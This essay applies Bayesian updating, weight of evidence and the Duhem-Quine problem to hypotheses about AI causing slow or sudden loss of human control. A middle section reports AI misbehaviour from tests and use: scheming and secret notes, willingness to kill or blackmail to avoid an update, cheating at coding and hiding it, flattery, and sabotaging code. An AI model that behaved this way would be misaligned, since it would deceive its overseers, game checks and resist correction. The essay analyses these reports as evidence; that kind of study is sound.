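Her credences can be represented by 1,000 possible worlds, with S true in 100 and O in 900. Trust falls in 60 of the S worlds and 450 of the O worlds. If the survey shows a fall, she can cross out every world in which trust held up. That leaves 510 worlds, and S is true in 60 of them, so her credence in S should rise from 10% to 11.8%. If trust holds up, 40 S worlds and 450 O worlds remain, and her credence in S should drop to 8.2%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this procedure conditionalization. A person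 sets her credence to zero in whatever the evidence rules out, then scales up the rest in proportion so that the total is 1.

The same result follows from algebra. Write E for the observation and P(S | E) for the probability of S given E. The probability that S and E are both true can be written in two ways, and so can the probability that O and E are both true:

P(S | E) × P(E) = P(E | S) × P(S)

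P(O | E) × P(E) = P(E | O) × P(O)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E):

P(S | E) / P(O | E) = [P(E | S) / P(E | O)] × [P(S) / P(O)]

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The reader's prior odds on S are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, so her posterior odds are 1.2 to 9, a probability of 11.8%. If trust holds up, the ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and her posterior odds are 0.8 to 9.

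The odds form is useful because P(E) is often impossible to work out, since it depends on every hypothesis that might be true, including those nobody has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that comparing two hypotheses requires only the ratios of their priors and of their likelihoods. The percentages are less secure than the odds because converting 1.2 to 9 into 11.8% assumes that S and O are the only possibilities.

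Bayesians often defend these rules with an argument about betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.15 in S and 0.90 in O, and will pay $15 for a ticket worth $100 if S is true and $90 for a ticket worth $100 if O is true. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so he spends $105 to receive $100. He would avoid this loss if his credences added up to 1. One weakness of the argument is that a person may have firm beliefs and hate gambling, and some philosophers would prefer a reason that has nothing to do with money.

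The 0.6 in the example depends on unstated auxiliary hypotheses. S makes a fall in trust more likely only if institutions already use AI widely enough to matter. Suppose the reader thinks there is an even chance that they do, and that under S the probability of a fall is 0.7 if they do and 0.5 if they don't. The average is 0.6. If she then learns that they do, the likelihood ratio for the same survey rises from 1.2 to 1.4, provided the probability under O stays at 0.5. Research into the auxiliary hypotheses can therefore make the same kind of observation more informative.

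### Weight of evidence

During the Second World War, Alan Turing used likelihood ratios to break German naval codes at Bletchley Park. His assistant, the statistician I. J. Good, told him that the idea was essentially an application of Bayes's theorem. Turing, who liked to work everything out for himself, answered, "I suppose so," as Good recalled in *Weight of Evidence*.

Turing and Good took the logarithm of the ratio, which Good called the weight of evidence:

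weight of evidence = log [P(E | S) / P(E | O)]

Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the final log-odds equal the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence. Good compared this to the scales of Themis, the Greek goddess of justice, with evidence for a hypothesis in one pan and evidence against it in the other. If two observations are independent given each hypothesis, their weights add, and their order does not matter.

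Turing called his unit the ban. One ban of evidence multiplies the odds by ten, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban. In one of Good's examples, a die is either fair or loaded to show a six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die as with the fair one, so each six adds about 3 decibans to the case for loading. Any other number is only four-fifths as probable with the loaded die, so it subtracts about 1 deciban.

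I. J. Good thought that a deciban, which multiplies the odds by about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can detect. The fall in trust is worth 0.8 decibans, so a person who relies on impressions could read the survey and not notice that it was evidence. She could also overreact and treat it as a vindication. A written calculation helps to prevent both mistakes.

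### When the expected evidence does not appear

A fall in trust raises the reader's credence in S by 1.8 percentage points, and its absence lowers her credence by the same amount after rounding. The near-match comes from the fact that the two outcomes are almost equally likely. But the average is always exact. She expects trust to fall with probability 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.51, so her expected posterior is:

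0.51 × 11.8% + 0.49 × 8.2% = 10%

An investigator's prior is her credence in a hypothesis before she checks whether some evidence E occurs. It must equal the average of the credences she would hold after each outcome, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this law in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It follows because the probability of a hypothesis is the probability that it is true and E occurs plus the probability that it is true and E does not occur. If one outcome would raise her credence, the other must lower it, so she cannot plan an investigation that she expects, on average, to make a fixed hypothesis look better.

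Yudkowsky's main example is from 1631, when Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a good life, because witches try to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. Each inference might have sounded plausible on its own, but they cannot all be right, because a good life and a wicked life cannot both make guilt more probable.

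Believers in S make the same mistake if they count both rising and falling incomes as support for it. They can repair the argument, though, since incomes may also barely change. Suppose they assign these probabilities:

| Incomes over ten years | If S is true | If O is true | Likelihood ratio | Credence in S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise strongly | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 10.9% |
| Barely change | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 4.3% |
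| Fall | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 13.5% |

Here both a boom and a slump support S. This reasoning is sound because stagnation would cut the credence in S by more than half. A critic told that opposite outcomes both favour S should ask which outcome would count against it, and by how much, because a hypothesis that no outcome would count against is self-sealing.

Claims about missing warnings need the same treatment. In 1942 Earl Warren, a California politician, argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign that a secret network was waiting to strike. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Yudkowsky replied that a secret network might well delay its sabotage, but that a lack of sabotage is even more likely if no network exists, so it was evidence against the network.

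The same reply applies to sudden takeover and to Christiano's influence-seeking systems, because both involve AI that would seem harmless at first. A quiet period is compatible with S, but it is evidence for S only if a warning is more likely under O than under S.

Years without a serious failure of automated systems are only weak evidence against S if such a failure was unlikely even under S. Suppose the chance of one in any year is 2% under S and 1% under O. A year with a failure would double the odds on S. A year without one would multiply them by 0.98/0.99, so ten such years in a row would reduce a credence of 10% in S only to 9.1%.

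The law has an exception that is relevant to S. Normally, someone who expects to be less worried about AI in 2040 should be less worried already, provided that the change will come from learning true things and reasoning well. Philosophers illustrate the exception with a woman who is eating spaghetti and is sure that in a year she will have forgotten what she ate. Her credence will predictably fall, but that gives her no reason to doubt that she is eating spaghetti now. If S is true, AI systems may reassure people who ought to be worried. A believer in S can therefore predict a complacent future without being inconsistent, but she should write down now which evidence would be a good reason to worry less.

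### Ten weak observations

One survey hardly changes credence, but ten observations of the same strength could change it a great deal, depending on their results and how independent they are of one another.

| Observations | Total factor | Weight in decibans | Credence in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Ten independent ones, all as S predicts | 6.2 | 7.9 | 41% |
| Ten independent ones, six as S predicts | 1.2 | 0.9 | 12% |
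| Ten independent ones, five as S predicts | 0.8 | −0.9 | 8.3% |
| Ten as S predicts, in three groups with one underlying fact each | 1.7 | 2.4 | 16% |
| Ten as S predicts, all repeating one fact | 1.2 | 0.8 | 11.8% |

Defenders of S are right that weak evidence can matter. No single item in the second row would persuade anyone, but together they raise a 10% credence to 41%. But the next two rows show the most likely results of ten observations, which are six successes if S is true and five if O is true. A typical decade of surveys would therefore leave a reader's credence about where it started. Even if S were true, ten successes in a row would happen only about 0.6% of the time.

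A newspaper reader is most likely to get the last two rows wrong. Ten articles about falling trust may all rest on the same poll. If they do, then after the first article, the probability that the next will report a fall is 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the next article adds no evidence. Ten separate polls in ten countries are better evidence, but a worldwide recession could lower trust in all of them. The usual remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends, is to group observations that depend on each other and treat each group as a single observation.

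Dependence can also strengthen evidence. Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble in one system to spread to others. Suppose that under S, a fall in trust raises the probability of a rise in corporate lobbying from 0.6 to 0.8, while under O the two are unrelated and the probability of a rise in lobbying stays at 0.5. Seeing both then multiplies the odds on S by (0.6 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.9, instead of the 1.4 for two independent observations, because the troubles occurring together is itself evidence for S. But a recession, a war or a scandal could link them just as closely under O. If a rise in lobbying also has a probability of 0.8 after a fall in trust under O, the second observation adds nothing and the total factor returns to 1.2. An investigator who cites a cluster of troubles as evidence for S has to show that ordinary causes would not have produced the same cluster.

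To go from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 9 to 1, a reader needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 81, or 19.1 decibans. If every observation came out as S predicts, 25 would be enough. But even if S is true, four in ten will come out the other way. Each success adds 0.79 decibans and each failure takes away 0.97, so the average gain is:

0.6 × 0.79 − 0.4 × 0.97 ≈ 0.087 decibans

At that rate, 19.1 decibans take about 218 independent observations.

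That is only an average, and Turing discovered that the spread around it is surprisingly wide. When weights of evidence follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of the mean. Good gave the example of an experiment expected to yield 16 decibans in favour of the truth, which would multiply the odds by 40. It has about a one-in-six chance of yielding less than 4 decibans, a factor of only two and a half. Good thought this disturbing for radar operators, who must decide whether a signal is real.

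Weak evidence shifts credence reliably only when there is a lot of it, which should worry anyone who wants to test S this way. If S is true, a careful reader still has about a one-in-six chance of ending up with a credence in S below a third after 218 observations, and about a 6% chance of ending up with a lower credence than she started with. She would need about 500 observations to have a 90% chance of reaching odds of at least 9 to 1 in favor of S.

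### Falsification as a special case

If an observation occurs that has zero probability under a hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is zero and so are the posterior odds. No later evidence can raise them. This is Popper's refutation by a black swan, stated in terms of probability, and it has the same asymmetry he noticed. A single observation can reduce credence in a hypothesis to zero, but observations can raise it to 1 only by reducing credence in every rival to zero.

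Bayesians can also explain why refutations are worth looking for. Suppose one hypothesis is true, and each independent test has at least a 10% chance of producing a result that its rival rules out. Then 19 tests have at least an 86% chance of refuting the rival. Physicists who look for proton decay rely on this reasoning. They watch trillions of protons for years because a single decay would refute the theory that protons never decay.

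S and O give no realistic observation a probability of zero, so neither can refute the other in this way. But the Bayesian approach deals easily with the probability statements that gave Popper so much trouble, and it needs no special rule about when to treat improbable results as impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a coin that lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. This result doesn't contradict the claim that the coin is fair, but it is about 18,000 times less probable if the coin is fair than if it is loaded to land heads three-quarters of the time. A person who had thought the coin 100 times more likely to be fair than loaded should now think it nearly 180 times more likely to be loaded.

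Popper's preference for bold predictions also has a Bayesian explanation. The probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to all the possible outcomes must add up to 1, so a hypothesis that allows for many outcomes cannot give a high probability to each. Imagine two versions of S. The vague version divides its probability evenly over ten possible ranges for labour's share of GDP in 2040, with 0.1 for each. The precise version puts 0.7 on the range below 45% and 0.02 on the range around 60%, where the share has been for a century. O puts 0.05 on the low range and 0.6 on the familiar one. Comparing each version separately with O, from a prior of 10%, gives these results:

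| Labour's share in 2040 | Credence in vague S | Credence in precise S |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 18% | 61% |
| Around 60% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The precise version gains far more credence if its prediction succeeds and loses more if it fails. The vague version also loses credence if labour's share stays in the familiar range, because O gave that range six times the probability that vague S did, even though defenders of vague S can say that it "allowed for" either result. Vague S could be sure of avoiding such a loss only by copying O's probabilities exactly, but then the likelihood ratio would always be 1 and no observation of labour's share could support S. As Yudkowsky put it, "only prohibitions constrain anticipation". A fair comparison should also give precise S a lower prior than vague S, because there are more ways for it to be wrong.

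Eddington's eclipse expedition shows how much evidence a single bold prediction can provide. If Einstein's theory made the shift in the stars' positions practically certain, and its rivals gave it a probability of 1%, the observation was worth 20 decibans. That is slightly more than the 218 weak observations are worth on average, so a defender of S who could find one such prediction would not need to count surveys.

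### Does enough evidence bring agreement?

The priors in these examples are arbitrary, and two readers may start from very different ones. Bayesians have a partial answer in theorems about what happens as evidence accumulates. According to one of these, the likelihood ratio convergence theorem, roughly, if a hypothesis is true and investigators keep making observations that distinguish it from a false rival, the likelihood ratio of the rival to the true hypothesis will very probably approach zero. The rival's posterior will then approach zero too, whatever its prior, even if each observation is only weak evidence.

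The theorem has several conditions:

- The two hypotheses must give different probabilities to at least some of the results.
- The observations must be independent given each hypothesis, or investigators must be able to sort them into independent packages. (A more general version relaxes this.)
- The observations must remain informative enough on average for the weight of evidence to keep growing.
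- The true hypothesis must have a prior above zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the theorem is useful without infinitely many observations, because it gives a minimum probability of success for any finite number. That minimum is very conservative because it has to hold for any pair of hypotheses. For observations as weak as the surveys, it would guarantee a 90% chance of reaching odds of 9 to 1 only after about 100,000 observations, although about 500 would actually be enough.

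A second family of results, which goes back to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, concerns two people who start with different credences but agree on what is possible. Each must be certain that their opinions will merge as their shared evidence grows without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual worries that this certainty does not guarantee agreement and that the long run may be too long. According to its *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, Gordon Belot also argued that such theorems require people to be somewhat arrogant, because they must be fully confident of succeeding at something they are typically not good at.

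In the short run, shared evidence can even widen a disagreement. Suppose one reader has a 30% credence in S and another has 2%, they agree on every likelihood, and they see ten independent observations come out as S predicts. The first reader is now at 73% and the second at 11%, so the gap has grown from 28 percentage points to 61. Both updated correctly, and the first reader's odds are still 21 times the second's. Nielsen and Stewart made the general point in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that a finite amount of shared evidence need not bring ideally rational people closer together, and that even an infinite amount does not guarantee it unless further conditions hold. Shaffer (2008) doubted that real communities meet such conditions, because their members would have to share exactly the same beliefs about an important set of possibilities.

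All of these theorems apply poorly to slow failure, which would happen once, to one interconnected world economy, so independent observations are scarce. If investigators could find ten a year as strong as the survey, collecting 218 would take about 22 years. If common causes reduced those ten to the equivalent of three independent observations, it would take over 70 years. By then AI and society would have changed so much that the first observations might be weak evidence about the later process.

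S and O differ least at the beginning, when people could most easily act, and most after AI has replaced human work on a large scale. The theorem shows only that the evidence will eventually come, not how much of it people should wait for.

The problem is worse if proxies such as official statistics gradually stop tracking what they are meant to measure, as Christiano worries, because each year's figures will then do less to distinguish S from O. Suppose investigators have ten independent observations a year, but the observations' average weight halves every year. The total is 0.87 decibans in the first year, 0.44 in the second and 0.22 in the third. However long they continue, the expected cumulative total never exceeds 1.75 decibans, which would raise a credence of 10% to about 14%. Convergence fails here even though S is true and the observations never stop. Measures that AI systems cannot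 easily influence are therefore worth much more to an investigator than their first-year weight suggests.

No amount of evidence gathered this century can test the word "irreversibly" in S. Anything people could observe in that time is just as probable if the loss of control will last two hundred years as if it is permanent, so a reader could divide credence between the two only by relying on an argument about mechanisms.

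The sudden takeover hypothesis meets the conditions even less well, because its defenders expect few distinctive observations beforehand and perhaps no observers afterwards. Slow failure at least provides a long series of observations, although they are weak evidence and not independent of one another.

### Popper's objection to inductive probability

Popper rejected Bayesian confirmation. He denied that corroboration is a probability, and he argued that a universal law has a probability of zero in an infinite universe. If so, no likelihood ratio could raise it, since any number times zero is zero. Bayesians reply that the rules of probability don't require a prior of zero for a universal law. Popper's argument wouldn't apply to S anyway, because S is about the future of one planet.

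Popper and Miller (1983) went further in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*. Their proof is short enough to work through using the survey. Let E be the fall in trust. S is logically equivalent to the two claims "S or E" and "S or not-E" together. E entails the first claim. Popper and Miller took the second to be the part of S that goes beyond E.

Before the survey, "S or E" and "S or not-E" each have a probability of 0.55. After it, the probability of "S or E" rises by 0.45 to 1, and the probability of "S or not-E" falls by 0.432 to 0.118. The two changes add up to 0.018, the rise in the reader's credence in S. So all of the gain comes from the part that E logically guarantees, and the part that goes beyond the evidence becomes less probable. The same happens with any hypothesis and any evidence, except in trivial cases. Popper and Miller concluded that evidence cannot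 give probabilistic support to what lies beyond it.

The arithmetic is correct, so Bayesians dispute the interpretation. It is odd to treat "S or not-E" as the part of S that goes beyond E, because it is true whenever E is false and so is bound to lose probability when E turns out to be true. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* reports Townsend's 1989 objection to the other half of the proof. If the rise in the probability of "S or E" is deductive support for S, then almost any evidence deductively supports any hypothesis, including one it contradicts. In the example, the fall in trust raises the probability of "O or E" from 0.96 to 1, so it would deductively support O even though it makes O less probable. Popper and Miller were careful not to call the rise in "S or E" deductive support, but then they needed another way to complete the proof.

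A more practical reply is to look at what the reader should expect next. Before the first survey, she gives a second, independent survey a 51.0% probability of showing a fall. Afterwards she gives it 51.2%. The change is tiny, but it is enough to count as learning from experience, because it concerns an outcome that she has not observed and that the first survey does not logically imply. Popper could fairly answer that the change depends on her prior and on the likelihoods she chose, and that with other choices she would have learned nothing about the second survey from the first.

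Bayesians can accept Popper's older point that success in tests is not a probability. Good remarked that a dozen British codebreakers had taken this for granted eighteen years before Popper announced it as an important finding. They scored evidence in decibans, which measure weight of evidence rather than probability. Good thought that weight of evidence had all the properties Popper wanted in a measure of corroboration.

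The distinction is useful for judging people who assign a probability to S. Suppose two people both say 41%. One started at 10% and has seen ten independent predictions come true, so she has 7.9 decibans of evidence. The other started at 41% and has seen no evidence, so only the first has any to show a sceptic.

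## Where Bayesian updating fails to constrain belief

The reader who went from 10% to 41% after ten successful predictions had compared the slow-failure hypothesis (S) only with the ordinary-trouble hypothesis (O). She left out the correctable-harm hypothesis (M), under which AI also does early damage. Suppose she now assigns priors of 0.1 to S, 0.3 to M and 0.6 to O. Each early sign, such as a fall in trust, has a probability of 0.6 under S and M, and 0.5 under O.

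| Signs seen | S | M | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 20 | 24% | 72% | 4% |
| 50 | 25% | 75% | 0.02% |

Ten signs raise her credence in M by 30 percentage points and in S by only 10. Each sign multiplies the odds of S and of M against O by the same amount, so the odds of S against M stay at 1 to 3. Her credence in S therefore can never pass 25%, even if she rules out O.

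The ceiling is P(S) / [P(S) + P(M)], so it depends entirely on the priors. If S and M have equal priors, the ceiling is 50%. If a reader leaves M out, there is no ceiling, and S looks far better supported than it is. An article that lists the harms AI is already causing and concludes that people are losing control also leaves M out.

Arguments about sudden takeover have a similar limit, since a friendly chatbot and one that only pretends to be friendly behave alike for now.

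### Rivals nobody has stated

M was easy to put back because people had already described it. Other rivals may be missing because nobody has thought of them. The philosopher Kyle Stanford called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* explains that scientists often arrive at a theory by eliminating its competitors. If there are probably unconceived theories that are at least as plausible, scientists should not assign a high credence to the theory that remains.

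For example, a small group of people might use AI to take control from everyone else and keep it (hypothesis C). S would be false because humans would still control society, O because AI did much of the damage, and M because nobody corrected it. C is not a new idea, but a reader who lists only S, M and O would leave it out.

Suppose she gives C a prior of 0.2 and scales the others down to 0.08 for S, 0.24 for M and 0.48 for O. If each early sign has a probability of 0.7 under C, then after ten signs C is at 70%, M at 18%, and S and O at 6% each. The ten signs that doubled her credence in S before now lower it from 8% to 6%. Adding C changes the percentages but not the odds between S and O, which are roughly even in both calculations.

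Bayesians can reserve some credence for a "catch-all" hypothesis that none of the stated hypotheses is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony advised giving it a fairly high prior. But the catch-all has no usable likelihood, because nobody can say how probable a fall in trust would be if the true hypothesis were one that no one has thought of.

*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) develops an "open-minded" Bayesianism that accepts this. A newly stated hypothesis takes its credence from the catch-all, and the ratios among the older hypotheses stay the same. A reader can use this rule to add C once she has heard of it, but not to decide how much credence to give the catch-all beforehand.

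Anyone who in 2015 divided their credence between a sudden AI takeover and no catastrophe at all had left out a rival hypothesis, slow failure.

### Likelihoods chosen after the event

Even with a complete list of hypotheses, people can choose the likelihoods after seeing what happened. A public dispute about sudden takeover shows how. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misbehaviour:

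1. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, wrote malware and left itself secret notes.
2. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine models out of ten were willing to kill a person to avoid an update, or at least acted as if they were.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks. One user found that it apologised and then cheated again where it was harder to spot.
4. xAI's Grok praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler".
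5. ChatGPT began to flatter its users after an update.
6. Chatbots encouraged delusions and suicide in some users.

Yudkowsky and Soares list six AI behaviours that they think are just what we should expect if AI systems have "alien drives", strange aims that match helpfulness only in ordinary conditions. Barnett and colleagues replied that all six are distinctly human, pointing out that Hitler was a real person. They thought the list fitted a theory of "human drives" better and so counted against the theory of alien drives.

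Yudkowsky and Soares compared alien drives with the theory that AI is easy to make nice, whereas Barnett and colleagues compared them with human drives. Suppose the blackmail in Anthropic's tests had a probability of 0.3 given alien drives, 0.4 given human drives and 0.05 if AI is easy to make nice. With equal priors, the probability of alien drives rises from 33% to 40%, that of human drives rises to 53%, and that of "easy to make nice" falls to 7%. Each side would then be right that the evidence favours its theory over the one it attacked.

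But these probabilities are invented, and any that either side supplied now would be too. Someone who has already seen the blackmail can always find a reason why her theory made it likely. The behaviours would count as evidence only if each side had written down beforehand what its theory predicted. The table suggests what those predictions might have been, but neither side made them.

| Behaviour | Prediction from alien drives | Prediction from human drives |
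|---|---|---|
| Scheming and blackmail | Stories about well-behaved AI make little difference. | Stories about better characters make it rarer. |
| Killing to avoid an update | Models are just as willing when nothing a person would value is at stake. | Models are less willing when the victim is more sympathetic. |
| Cheating at programming | It continues when honest failure costs nothing. | It falls when honest failure costs nothing or detection is likely. |
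| Extremism | The opinions combine in ways that no human movement has combined them. | The opinions match those of real extremists. |
| Flattery | It drifts towards praise that people find bizarre. | It resembles the flattery of courtiers and salespeople. |
| Encouraging delusions | It continues when the user asks for contradiction. | It stops when agreement no longer pleases the user. |

Anthropic researchers have since run an experiment close to the one in the first row, reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that the model had treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI to behave, an expectation that probably came from science fiction. They trained a model on documents about the principles they wanted Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%,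 although the stories were not about blackmail. Misbehaviour was also more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

This favours a human origin for the blackmail, though the model seems to have copied people's ideas about machines more than people's own motives. Another result fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on situations resembling the test, it misbehaved less in the test but no less on other measures. The experiment is better evidence than the original list because the researchers changed one thing at a time and could have been wrong.

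Yudkowsky and Soares also describe stranger behaviour, such as chatbots that lapse into gibberish when they talk to each other, and a version of Claude that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. This behaviour is harder to call human, and Barnett and colleagues did not discuss it. They did address jailbreaks, which are odd inputs that make a model break its rules, and doubted that a future system would face inputs chosen to make it fail.

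A list of striking cases also doesn't show how rare they are. If a chatbot goes badly wrong in one conversation in ten million, a billion conversations will contain about a hundred such failures. Several theories allow for an error rate that low, so six failures from ordinary use hardly distinguish them. Laboratory tests are better in this respect because a result like "nine models out of ten" also counts the models that didn't fail.

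The dispute over alien preferences matters less for slow failure than for sudden takeover. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues called the question a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. That point applies even more to S, because in Christiano's account cheating and flattery are failures of a proxy whatever drives produce them, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on AI systems having drives at all.

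The mistake carries over completely. Suppose a believer in S reads about layoffs and says that S gave them a probability of 0.9. She must then accept that stable employment would have counted against S. If she would not have agreed to that before reading the news, she should not use the 0.9 afterwards. She will keep facing the same temptation as new cases appear. For example, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reported models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers, and people do all of those things.

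### Who takes the blame

Suppose a reader does write down her likelihoods and the prediction fails. She derived the prediction from S together with auxiliary hypotheses, so she has to decide which of them to doubt. This is the Duhem-Quine problem. The philosopher Jon Dorling argued in 1979 that we can use probability theory to work out how much a failed prediction should lower our confidence in each hypothesis.

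His example was the moon, which astronomers had found to be gradually speeding up. Laplace appeared to derive the effect from Newton's theory, which was seen as a triumph. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and once he corrected it, the theory gave the wrong figure. Astronomers gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter, but they hardly doubted Newton's theory.

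Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, explained why this was reasonable. He gave Newton's theory (T) a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis (A) a prior of 0.6, and treated them as independent. If both are true, the observed figure is impossible. If A is false, an unknown influence could have produced it whether or not T is true. If A is true and T is false, only about 2% of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by plausibility, could produce it. Here is the calculation for 10,000 possible worlds:

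| | Worlds before | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 5,400 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| T false, A true | 600 | 12 |
| T false, A false | 400 | 400 |

T is true in 3,600 of the remaining 4,012 worlds, so credence in Newton's theory slips from 90% to 89.7%. A is true in only 12 of them, so it collapses from 60% to 0.3%. (The table leaves out the chance of matching the exact figure, which Dorling put at 1 in 20, because it affects every surviving row equally and cancels.)

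Newton's theory lost little credence mainly because nearly all its rivals failed too, not because it started with a higher prior. Even if T starts at 60% and A at 90%, T falls only to 56%, while A falls to 7%. Dorling contrasted this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline. Marxists could blame an auxiliary hypothesis, such as an assumption about how much power workers had under capitalism. But most rival theories had implied all along that living standards would rise, so Marx's theory should have lost a great deal of credence.

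S can be in either position. In the earlier example, AI does half the paid work in Denmark and the government goes on serving its citizens. Here T is the claim that states serve their citizens less once they need the citizens' work less, and A is the assumption that automating half the work is enough to have this effect. Suppose a reader gives T a prior of 0.3 and A a prior of 0.6.

| How well rivals to T explain the result when A is true | T afterwards | A afterwards |
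|---|---|---|
| Only 2% of them can, as with the moon | 29% | 2% |
| As well as T does when A is false | 15% | 51% |

The bottom row is closer to the truth, because people who believe in M would have expected Denmark to stay well governed. A defender of S who blames the whole failure on A claims the protection that Newton's theory had without meeting the condition for it.

She would meet that condition if a survey showed trust in government jumping by 30 points in a year when nothing else had changed. Such a jump is very improbable under each of S, M and O. The pollster has probably changed the question, so she should lower her credence in the three hypotheses only slightly, if at all.

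Blaming A also limits what she can claim later. If she decides after Denmark that automating half the work is not enough, she can't count it as a successful prediction if the government of a half-automated Portugal stops listening to its citizens.

The same test applies to the hypothesis of sudden takeover. When chatbots turned out to be mostly friendly, its believers could blame the assumption that hostile aims would already be visible. They should lose little credence in the hypothesis if they gave that assumption a low prior before chatbots existed, but if they lowered it afterwards, they are excusing the theory. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of something like this, because Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly.

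The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a simpler treatment in 2001. He separated the effect an observation has because it refutes T and A together from any other effect it has. If T and A are independent, his formula for the credence in T afterwards is:

P(T) × [1 − P(A)] / [1 − P(T) × P(A)]

It requires no estimate of how well the rivals do, and the more probable of the two hypotheses always keeps more of its credence. With Dorling's priors, the probability of T falls to 78% and that of A to 13%.

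Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this simplification is much stronger than it looks. The formula gives the observation's full effect on T only if the observation is exactly as probable when T is false as when T is true and A is false. In the moon example, on the scale of the table, the probability is 0.41 in the first case and 1 in the second. Strevens's formula lowers the probability of Newton's theory by 12 percentage points, while the full calculation lowers it by less than half a point. For Denmark the condition roughly holds, and the formula gives the same 15% as the table. A defender of S who thinks this too harsh would have to show that M does not explain Denmark so well.

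In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Mayo (1996) had already objected to the whole approach, calling Dorling's calculation a homework problem in which a philosopher looks for probabilities that yield the verdict scientists reached. Swapping T and A throughout gives the opposite verdict, and the calculation doesn't show which assignment the evidence warrants. Dorling's priors also left a probability of only 0.1 for all rivals to Newton's theory combined, including those nobody had thought of.

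Mayo would blame a hypothesis only after a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. Weak evidence for A was a good reason not to condemn Newton's theory, but it didn't justify being 99.7% sure that A was false. To justify that confidence, the claim that tidal friction was responsible would itself have had to pass a severe test.

This is good advice for anyone defending S. If she blames the Danish result on the taxes people still pay, she should compare half-automated countries that depend on wage taxes to different degrees. A Bayesian can accept the advice too, since the comparison would give her a reason for her credence in A that does not come from wanting to save T.

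### Why experts start so far apart

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero, according to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, according to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). If "effectively zero" means one in a million, bringing such a person to even odds on S would take 60 decibans of evidence, or nearly 700 surveys of the kind described earlier, on average, even if S is true. If it means exactly zero, no evidence would be enough.

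Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people could switch off, and others as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried tended to know least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation.

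Field concluded that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That may help, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so their worry could be what led them to learn the concepts. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

The survey also provides little evidence about S, because its questions about off switches and self-preservation mostly concern takeover. An economist could see AI as a perfectly controllable tool and still expect companies to use it to replace the workers whose taxes governments depend on.

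People's priors differ partly because they choose different precedents. Laplace's rule estimates the chance that something will happen next time by adding one to the number of past occurrences, adding two to the number of past cases, and dividing the first total by the second. Suppose someone counts ten earlier technologies, such as electricity, none of which ended human control. The rule gives a 1/12, or 8%, chance that AI will. Suppose someone else compares AI with oil wealth, because both can free a government from needing its citizens' work, and finds that seven oil states out of ten neglect their citizens. The rule then gives 8/12, or 67%. These counts are only illustrative, but no formula determines which comparison is right.

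Koçak and colleagues found this kind of disagreement among podcast guests discussing jobs. The optimists pointed out that new work had replaced old in the past, and some pessimists answered that this pattern would not repeat because AI extends to thinking itself. On existential risk, claims about causes made up 29% of the guests' premises but 40% of their basic disagreements.

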